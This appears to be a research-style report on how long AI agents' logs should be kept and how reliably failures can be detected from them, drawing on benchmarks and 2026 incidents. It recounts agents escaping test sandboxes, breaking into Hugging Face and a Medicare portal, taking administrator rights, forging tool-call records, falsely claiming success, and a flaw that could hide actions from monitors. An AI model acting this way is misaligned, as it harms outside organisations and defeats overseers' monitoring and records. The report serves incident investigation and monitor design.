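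Whether a complaint would have come in time depends on how much the agent had done since the deletion. As with a cockpit voice recorder (CVR), an idle night would not have used up any of the window. If the agent stopped soon after the deletion, Lemkin could have questioned it for most of an hour before the log overwrote the deletion command. A one-minute window would have held only about four steps, so his first few questions could have overwritten the evidence.

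Even the one-hour log might not have covered the start of the freeze. An investigator would need the full context of the call that produced the deletion command to check whether it still included the instruction. The recorder should therefore save that context as well as the last hour of new text.

There may also have been earlier warnings. The Register's article describes Lemkin's complaints about fake data and fake reports before it turns to the deletion. If those complaints had led Replit to keep the project's logs longer, the company would have had a record of the lead-up to the deletion, whatever happened later.

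The rollback that restored the data could also have erased the conversation that led to its deletion, though Replit may well have kept another copy on its servers. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards later database changes and the "AI conversation context". A recorder for such an agent should treat a rollback as a trigger, save the log before the rollback begins, and store the copy outside the project.

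## How reliably can an agent's failure be detected from its record?

Many failures of AI agents produce no error code or other simple signal, so a program has to recognise them from the text of the task and the agent's actions. A recorder's trigger mainly needs to detect whether a run has failed, whereas the best-known benchmarks test whether a model can find the specific step where the run went wrong.

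### Finding the step that went wrong

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces from agents that researched questions on the web or fixed software bugs. Four annotators who knew software engineering marked 841 errors in them. Labelling and checking took about two hours per trace. When models had to give both the location and the type of each error, the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on web research and 5% on bug fixing. The length of the traces was part of the difficulty, and three of the eight models couldn't take in the longest ones.

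*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts identified the agent responsible and the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark whose traces also include the text each agent received.

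| Benchmark | Traces | Who labelled them | How far people agreed | Best score for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues | 148, nearly all with errors | four annotators | reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the spans they checked | 55% for web research, 24% for bug fixing |
| Who&When, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 failed runs from 127 systems | three experts | each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels | 14% |
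| TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues | 220 failed runs from three systems | several experts | 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement | 33% |

The agreement figures for TRAIL and TraceElephant aren't comparable. TRAIL's reviewers started from someone else's labels, which probably made them less likely to disagree. TraceElephant's experts first worked independently, and they agreed only moderately well about the step.

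TRAIL's location scores also overstate how well models find errors. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), the benchmark measures the share of a model's named locations that match a marked error. A model that names few locations can therefore score well while missing most of the errors.

None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can detect a failure. Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, and TRAIL's annotators found errors in 144 of its 148 traces, so a program that labeled every TRAIL trace faulty would be right 97% of the time.

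Scores for locating failures have risen since 2025. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that the best published results on Who&When are 52% for automatically generated systems and 28% for a hand-built one, up from 26% and 9% in the original tests. They also point out that always naming the last step, without reading the record, is right 12% of the time on the hand-built system, which is better than the original 9%.

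Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by planting the errors themselves. To build the *Who&When Pro* benchmark (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), researchers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and then introduced an error. They kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Planted errors are also useful for training. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained partly on planted errors, that did better on Who&When than much larger general models. But agents may make mistakes that researchers don't think to plant.

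Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and could confirm a point of no return in 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent stopped before it had finished, and the benchmark labels the point where it stopped. On one set of these runs, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time.

A recorder shouldn't depend on a model to choose which steps of a failed run to save. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. A recorder that saved only the last 20 steps would lose that decision. Storing the text of the whole task costs very little.

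The TraceElephant tests support saving what each agent received as well as what it wrote. In one test, a model identified the faulty step in 30% of runs with the full trace, but in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning parts of the task raised accuracy from 30% to 33%. In these tests the model had the correct answer to the task, which a program monitoring a live agent usually doesn't have. Without the answer, accuracy fell from 33% to 28%.

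### Runs that end in apparent success

Failures are hardest to notice when the agent reports that everything went well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and describes an airline's agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database contains no refund. The log may contain no error code, and the last message is what a successful run would have produced.

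To measure how often agents claim success after failing, Advani used 9,876 published runs from eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program checks whether each run succeeded by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming success. Advani identified these by searching for phrases such as "successfully", then checked 200 by hand. The search and the hand check agreed in 91.5% of cases, or 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

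Companies often monitor agents by having another language model, called a judge, read the log and decide whether the agent succeeded. A common score for a judge is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. Advani tested how well five judges, given several sets of instructions, could tell false successes from real ones. The best score, 64%, came from hiding the agent's final message. Giving the same judge the full task specification produced 63%.

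The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence that the task was done. They rated runs with phrases like "has been processed" as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the database. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. However, the judges trained to reason step by step did no better than the others in this test.

A much simpler program did better, scoring about 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. It counts words and pairs of words and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. However, it needs labelled failures from the same kind of work. Its score fell below 70% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

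Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the simple program catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is probably unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test but about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only 22% of the false successes. The scores of 83% and 64% are a better comparison.

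Naagarajan and Streif looked for signs of failure inside the model. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before each action and measured how much they differed from those in successful runs. This method scored 79% on 660 runs. Using only the transcript's length scored 64%, and a judge that called 99% of the runs failures scored 43%. On runs without tool errors, the activation method scored only 62%, not far from guessing.

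Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, so the agent was much weaker than one a company would normally use. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model from a provider usually doesn't have. Storage is less of an obstacle, since one of the smaller models has 4,096 such numbers per step, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, close to the 10 kilobytes assumed earlier for a step's text.

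A program can also check the agent's claim by looking for the refund in the database. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. Advani cautions that this is a single example, and the tasks differ in other ways. A database check could also miss a refund to the wrong customer.

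Rules about what an agent should have done can catch failures that don't show in its answer. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that extracts values from technical datasheets. The researchers planted 50 failures by withholding tools the agent was supposed to use. Scoring the agent's output flagged none of them, while rules applied to its tool calls flagged all 50. The paper acknowledges that this perfect score was guaranteed, because the rules checked for the same tools the researchers had withheld.

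Sometimes an agent's log doesn't show the harm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies coding agents whose programs pass their tests but contain a security flaw. The log of such a run ends with a list of passed tests, and the damage begins when somebody exploits the flaw, perhaps months later. In all the cases in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the failing component reported that it was working. The failures were discovered through wrong results downstream or an outside audit.

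An audit of many runs can find a problem that no single log would reveal. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. When the agent's stored notes about the user mentioned distrust of mainstream media, it cited sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims 6.3 percentage points more often. Any one of these answers could also have appeared without those notes. To find such a pattern in live use, an operator needs records of many ordinary runs, which is another reason to save some at random.

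### When almost every alarm is false

Even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 does serious harm, and that a trigger fires on 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the others. In a million runs,

harmful runs = 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

true hits = 100 × 0.90 = 90, which leaves 10 misses

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

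Triggers in driving studies have the same problem, though the events researchers look for there may be less rare. Rates of 90% and 1% are also better than tests so far support. The table applies measured rates, calculated from published results, to the same million runs.

| Trigger | Harmful runs caught | False alarms among other runs | True hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
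| The assumed trigger | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Advani's word-counting program, strict setting | 51% | 1.5% | 51 | about 15,000 | 0.3% |
| The same program, loose setting | 89% | 15% | 89 | about 150,000 | 0.06% |
| Naagarajan and Streif's detector | 63% | 10% | 63 | about 100,000 | 0.06% |

These rates come from failed customer-service tasks, and serious harm might be easier or harder to detect. But a somewhat better trigger wouldn't change the result much. A trigger that still caught 90 harmful runs in a million could raise only 90 false alarms if half of its alarms were to be real, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%.

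TRAIL's annotators needed at least half an hour to label a trace. At that speed, reviewing the 10,089 alarms from the assumed trigger would take about 5,000 hours, roughly the yearly work of three people, or 56 hours for each harmful run found. That might be worthwhile for a company whose agents can delete live databases, but not for one whose agents occasionally lose a $40 refund. With 111 false alarms for every real one, reviewers might well start to skim.

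Storing the text of the same 10,089 runs would take about 24 gigabytes and cost about 50 cents a month, assuming each run lasts an hour and using the size and price assumed earlier.

### Setting a looser trigger for keeping

An operator can therefore set a looser trigger for keeping a record than for alerting a person. Both triggers can use the same suspicion score with different thresholds. A run with a moderate score stays in storage longer, and one with a very high score also goes to a reviewer.

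Advani's program catches 51% of failures at its strict setting and 89% at its loose one, but the loose setting produces ten times as many false alarms. That would make it a bad way to choose which records people review, but a good way to choose which to keep, because even 150,000 hour-long records would take only 360 gigabytes and cost about $7 a month to store.

Keeping data only when a trigger fires saves much more money on bulky records such as screenshots than on text. A million hours of screenshots would take about 120 terabytes and cost $2,400 a month to store, while keeping them for only 1% of runs would cost $24 a month. If customers expect the operator to delete their data, a false trigger also harms their privacy, because it keeps text the operator should have deleted.

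The two triggers also have different deadlines. An alert is most useful while somebody can still stop the agent or undo the damage, but a trigger that saves the record only has to fire before the recorder erases the data. Once the record is saved, a slower and more expensive program can examine it. Suppose a second program checks the 10,089 saved runs, again catching 90% of the harmful ones and raising false alarms on 1% of the rest. If its mistakes were independent of the first trigger's, it would flag 81 harmful runs and about 100 others, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. Reviewers could read all the flagged runs in about 90 hours.

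The two programs' mistakes won't be fully independent, because the same confident summary can cause both to err. When Advani combined the word-counting program with a judge, the score rose only from 83.4% to 85.5%. A second check would probably add more if it used different evidence, such as the state of the database.

Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use a failure detector to quietly drop failed runs instead of passing them to a reviewer, and they recommend making the alerts part of the audit trail. A recorder should therefore save each alert with its run and log any later deletion of either.

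Neither threshold helps with the ten harmful runs that the assumed trigger misses. The operator keeps the records of those runs only for the normal retention window, unless somebody notices the harm and reports it before the window ends.

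## How long must an agent's records be kept?

An agent's records must last until someone discovers that something went wrong and stops the records from being deleted. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests or broken into other organisations' computers, and the published dates show that discovery can take weeks. OpenAI noticed one escape within 15 minutes but took about eight weeks to learn that an agent had got into an Australian government website. By comparison, the longer of the two notification delays in the NTSB's list of lost cockpit recordings was four days.

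### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began escaping on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

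Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

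The two companies could match their findings because both still had records of the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions by combining its own platform logs with logs from an online code sandbox the agents had used.

The trouble had started on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to break through Artifactory to reach the internet. Within a week other agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and by 26 May some had got online. At about that time one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue.

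Artifactory then failed under the load, and on 5 July responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline and preserved its storage, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not realised how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings the company missed and failed to act on.

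The detection delay for the May activity is hard to state as one number. Someone noticed part of it almost at once, but OpenAI apparently didn't recognize its full importance until after 20 July, 55 to 73 days later. A retention window has to cover the longer delay, because people won't save a log they don't think matters.

### Gaps in the saved logs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

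Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run. One reason was that the agent's working environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, which removed the latest part of the log. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated when they happened, and OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 tool calls as a check. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified a tool call so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. These forgeries were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

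The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. Keeping the logs longer would not have fixed any of these defects, though storing a copy of the message board where the agents couldn't reach it would have helped with this one.

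METR's visits also show that an investigation can need new records weeks after the runs it covers. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR described the limits of this selection, and on its third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave it 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the message board. By then the earliest runs were 39 days old.

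Suppose OpenAI had deleted logs after 30 days, and on 20 July had placed a hold (an instruction not to delete certain records) on only those 285 transcripts. It would have deleted the rest between 6 and 12 August, before anyone knew they were needed for the investigation. A hold should therefore cover every run from the period in question, including runs that look irrelevant.

### The Medicare portal

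On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

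OpenAI learned of the breach only because it still had the record. If the company had kept records for only 30 days, this one would have expired on 18 July, two days before it connected its agents with Hugging Face and had a reason to look through old runs. Services Australia, which operates the portal, might never have noticed the breach by itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

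That email went out on 10 September, at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. It went to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff read it about 36 hours later. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

Waiting also uses up the victim's retention window. On 18 September, Services Australia was still checking its logs to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. A server that deleted its logs after 90 days would have erased its record of the breach on 17 September, unless somebody had placed a hold on the logs after reading the email.

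### The delays compared

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. It probably discovered this after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted other developers to check their records. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic has since searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a May test of its Gemini model.

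Two later cases at OpenAI took much less time. In September, a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Around the end of the month, OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another breach.

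| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | Days until discovery | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | probably late July | up to 120 | 30 July |
| OpenAI, message board and first internet access | 8 to 26 May | partly about 26 May, fully after 20 July | at least 55 to 73 for the full picture | August |
| Google, Gemini test | May | unknown | at most 152 | September |
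| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | up to 55 | late September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, network setting | September | within 15 minutes | 0 | September |
| OpenAI, New South Wales | about the end of September | apparently at once | no more than 2 | by 6 October |

The next table applies four retention windows to these delays, on the assumption that the developer stops all deletion on the day of discovery. For the message board, the table uses 20 July as that day. For Google, it uses the month when the company confirmed the incident, which is pessimistic because the company may have discovered it earlier.

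| Incident | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | lost | lost | earliest runs probably lost | kept |
| OpenAI, message board | lost | lost | kept | kept |
| Google, Gemini test | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | lost | lost | kept | kept |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | only the last day kept | kept | kept | kept |
| OpenAI, the two later cases | kept | kept | kept | kept |

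A 90-day window would have been just too short for some of the runs at Anthropic. The company's records would have reached back to 22 April if it discovered the breaches on 21 July, but only to 1 May if it discovered them on 30 July, by which time the records of every April run would have been lost.

### Incidents nobody has discovered

The 180-day window passes every test partly because the table covers such a short period. The earliest event dates from April and the latest disclosure from early October, so no delay in the table could be much longer than six months. Suppose two agents caused harm on 1 May 2026, and one case was discovered after 60 days and the other after 400. The first would have been public by the summer, but the second could not appear in any such table until June 2027.

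Deletion makes this bias worse. A company that erases its logs after 30 days can't find a three-month-old breach by searching them, so it will report only short delays and may conclude that 30 days is enough. By contrast, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review of its old runs now goes back to November 2025, so the company still has at least some records from about eleven months before the hearing.

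The table also covers few cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The delays in most of those cases might be shorter or longer than those in the table.

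The incidents in the table fall roughly into two groups, those that a monitor caught within minutes and those that people found days or months later. A better monitor moves some incidents into the first group, but the retention window has to be long enough for the rest, including those in which an agent has avoided the monitor.

That is a realistic possibility. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

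### What providers keep by default

When a company rents a model, the provider usually keeps a copy of the model's inputs and outputs for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic deleted this text after 30 days by default but could keep it for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. That year, OpenAI also kept text sent through its API for 30 days as standard, and Google kept text sent through the Gemini API for 55 days. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for five years if they let it train models on them, which shows that a company will store text for a long time when it has a use for it.

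Many companies also send their agents' traces to a separate logging service. In 2025 LangSmith, a commercial service, kept ordinary traces for 14 days and extended traces for 400 days. It moved a trace to the longer period when somebody attached feedback to it, so a user's complaint within the first two weeks could keep the record from being deleted after 14 days. Langfuse, an open-source alternative, kept traces indefinitely unless the operator set a limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stored transcripts on the user's own computer and deleted them after 30 days unless the user changed the setting.

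These defaults apply to customers' work, but the incidents in the table happened in the developers' own tests and training. If incidents caused by customers' agents take as long to discover, a default of 14 or 30 days will lose most of the records.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible. They suggest that strict conditions for getting these contracts could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. The conditions would do little to prevent mistakes, since an agent used by a carefully vetted bank can still pay the wrong customer.

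A customer with a zero-retention contract can still keep its own log, because the agent's software often runs on the customer's machines and passes on every tool call. That log may lack the model's full written reasoning, which providers often don't return. The provider also can't search that customer's past runs when it learns of a new kind of failure, the way OpenAI searched its own runs. The customer therefore takes over most of the job of keeping evidence.

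### The European six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation.

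Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only logs under that organisation's control. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. Parliament and the member states postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. A general coding or research agent will often fall outside the high-risk class, so the Act might not have required logs of the agents in the table even if these duties had been in force.

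Six months is long enough for every delay in the table. Software set to keep records for 180 days could delete them too early, because six months can last up to 184 days. Article 12 requires a record of events but doesn't explicitly require the operator to keep every prompt and response. A company could therefore meet the minimum with a log that shows when an agent acted but leaves out the web page that misled it.

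### The case against keeping everything

An agent's log can contain a customer's emails, medical questions, source code and passwords. Most of the people whose data is in the log have nothing to do with any incident, and a longer retention window exposes more of them. Pilots raised this objection when the FAA lengthened the cockpit recorder's window. European data protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

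A court can override a company's retention period, as happened in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper and other publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would erase the evidence. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, but the order required it to keep those chats.

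The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid accounts, and business customers who used the API without a zero-retention contract. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations from its ordinary storage, with identifying details removed.

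A court can thus override a company's promise that only safety investigators will read its logs. The order did not affect API customers with zero-retention contracts, because there was nothing to preserve. The risk of such an order is a strong argument for deleting text that nobody is likely to need. It is a weaker argument against preserving records after an agent's failure, because that hold can be limited to certain agents and dates. The court's order was broader because nobody knew which users had evaded a paywall.

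Stored records can also help an attacker. During the Hugging Face incident, agents left a signing key and code for forging administrator credentials in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators who preserve such files need to move them to a separate system and cancel any passwords or keys they contain.

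Storage is cheap compared with the work of searching it. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents and has said that this costs more than $500,000 a day. At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier,

storage = 50,000,000 GB × $0.02 = $1 million a month

review = $500,000 × 30 = $15 million a month.

A small company with a few thousand runs would pay almost nothing to store or search its records. For a large company, the cost of searching matters more than the cost of storage, but the company can put off searching until it has a reason to look.

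### A schedule with several windows

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer when an investigation needs them. A company could publish a redacted log in an incident report, and investigators could ask for the full one. This answers much of the privacy objection, because most text is deleted on schedule and few people see the rest. But they don't say how long the initial period should be, and the Medicare case suggests that 30 days is too short.

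A single retention window for all records would also be wasteful, because some records are much larger or more private than others. The agents in the table were working on developers' tests and training tasks, which contain far less private text than customers' work. So a developer can keep records of its own runs much longer than records of its customers' runs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder divides the log another way, separating each action's content from a short entry with the time, the name of the tool and a code computed from the content. An operator could delete the content after a few months and keep the entry. If somebody later produced a copy of the deleted content, the operator could use the code to check whether it was genuine.

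Two details of that design matter for deletion. The recorder can encrypt the content, but it can recompute every key from one master secret, so throwing away the key to a single action would not make that action unreadable. The operator has to delete the encrypted text itself. Anyone could also work out very short content, such as a yes-or-no answer, from its code by computing the codes for the likely answers and comparing them.

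The schedule below combines these ideas. The costs are based on 1,000 agents working round the clock, a trigger that flags 1% of runs, and the sizes and storage price assumed earlier.

| Record | Window | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and copies of screens | 7 days | $403 |
| Full text of customers' runs | 90 days | $104 |
| Full text of the developer's own tests and training runs | one year | $420 |
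| Text and screenshots of runs that a trigger has flagged | two years | $429 |
| Short entries without content, for all runs | two years | $43 |
| Anything under a hold | until the investigation ends | depends on its scope |

The short entries should also name the outside organisation that the agent contacted, which Bindschaedler and colleagues' version omits. Otherwise a developer couldn't tell a victim, for example, whether one of its agents visited a certain website on 18 June. For customers' runs in the EU's high-risk class, the cautious choice is to keep the full text for six months as well, unless data protection law forbids it.

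The next table applies the schedule to the incidents of 2026, assuming that no trigger fired. The last column shows what would have happened if the same agent had been working for a customer.

| Incident | What the schedule keeps | If it had been a customer's run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | full text | short entries, and perhaps the text of later runs |
| OpenAI, message board | full text | full text |
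| Google, Gemini test | full text | possibly only short entries |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | full text | full text, with about 35 days to spare |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | full text, and screenshots from the last day | the same |
| OpenAI, the two later cases | everything | everything |

The schedule would have kept the text of every known incident, but this is only weak support for it, because the table of delays helped to choose the windows. For customers' runs, some records would be lost in return for privacy. With only the short entries, a developer could confirm that an agent had contacted the victim and warn any other organisations it had contacted, but couldn't explain why the agent had contacted them.

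A developer can check whether its retention windows are long enough by running each improved detector over all its stored logs and noting the age of the incidents it finds. If it keeps finding incidents in the oldest month, it has probably deleted older ones and should lengthen the window. Finding none in that month would be harder to interpret, because earlier models may have been less able to break into anything.

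Records of confirmed incidents remain useful after an investigation ends. OpenAI replayed the stored activity from July through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A developer can keep such records as test cases for future monitors once it has removed the passwords and personal data.
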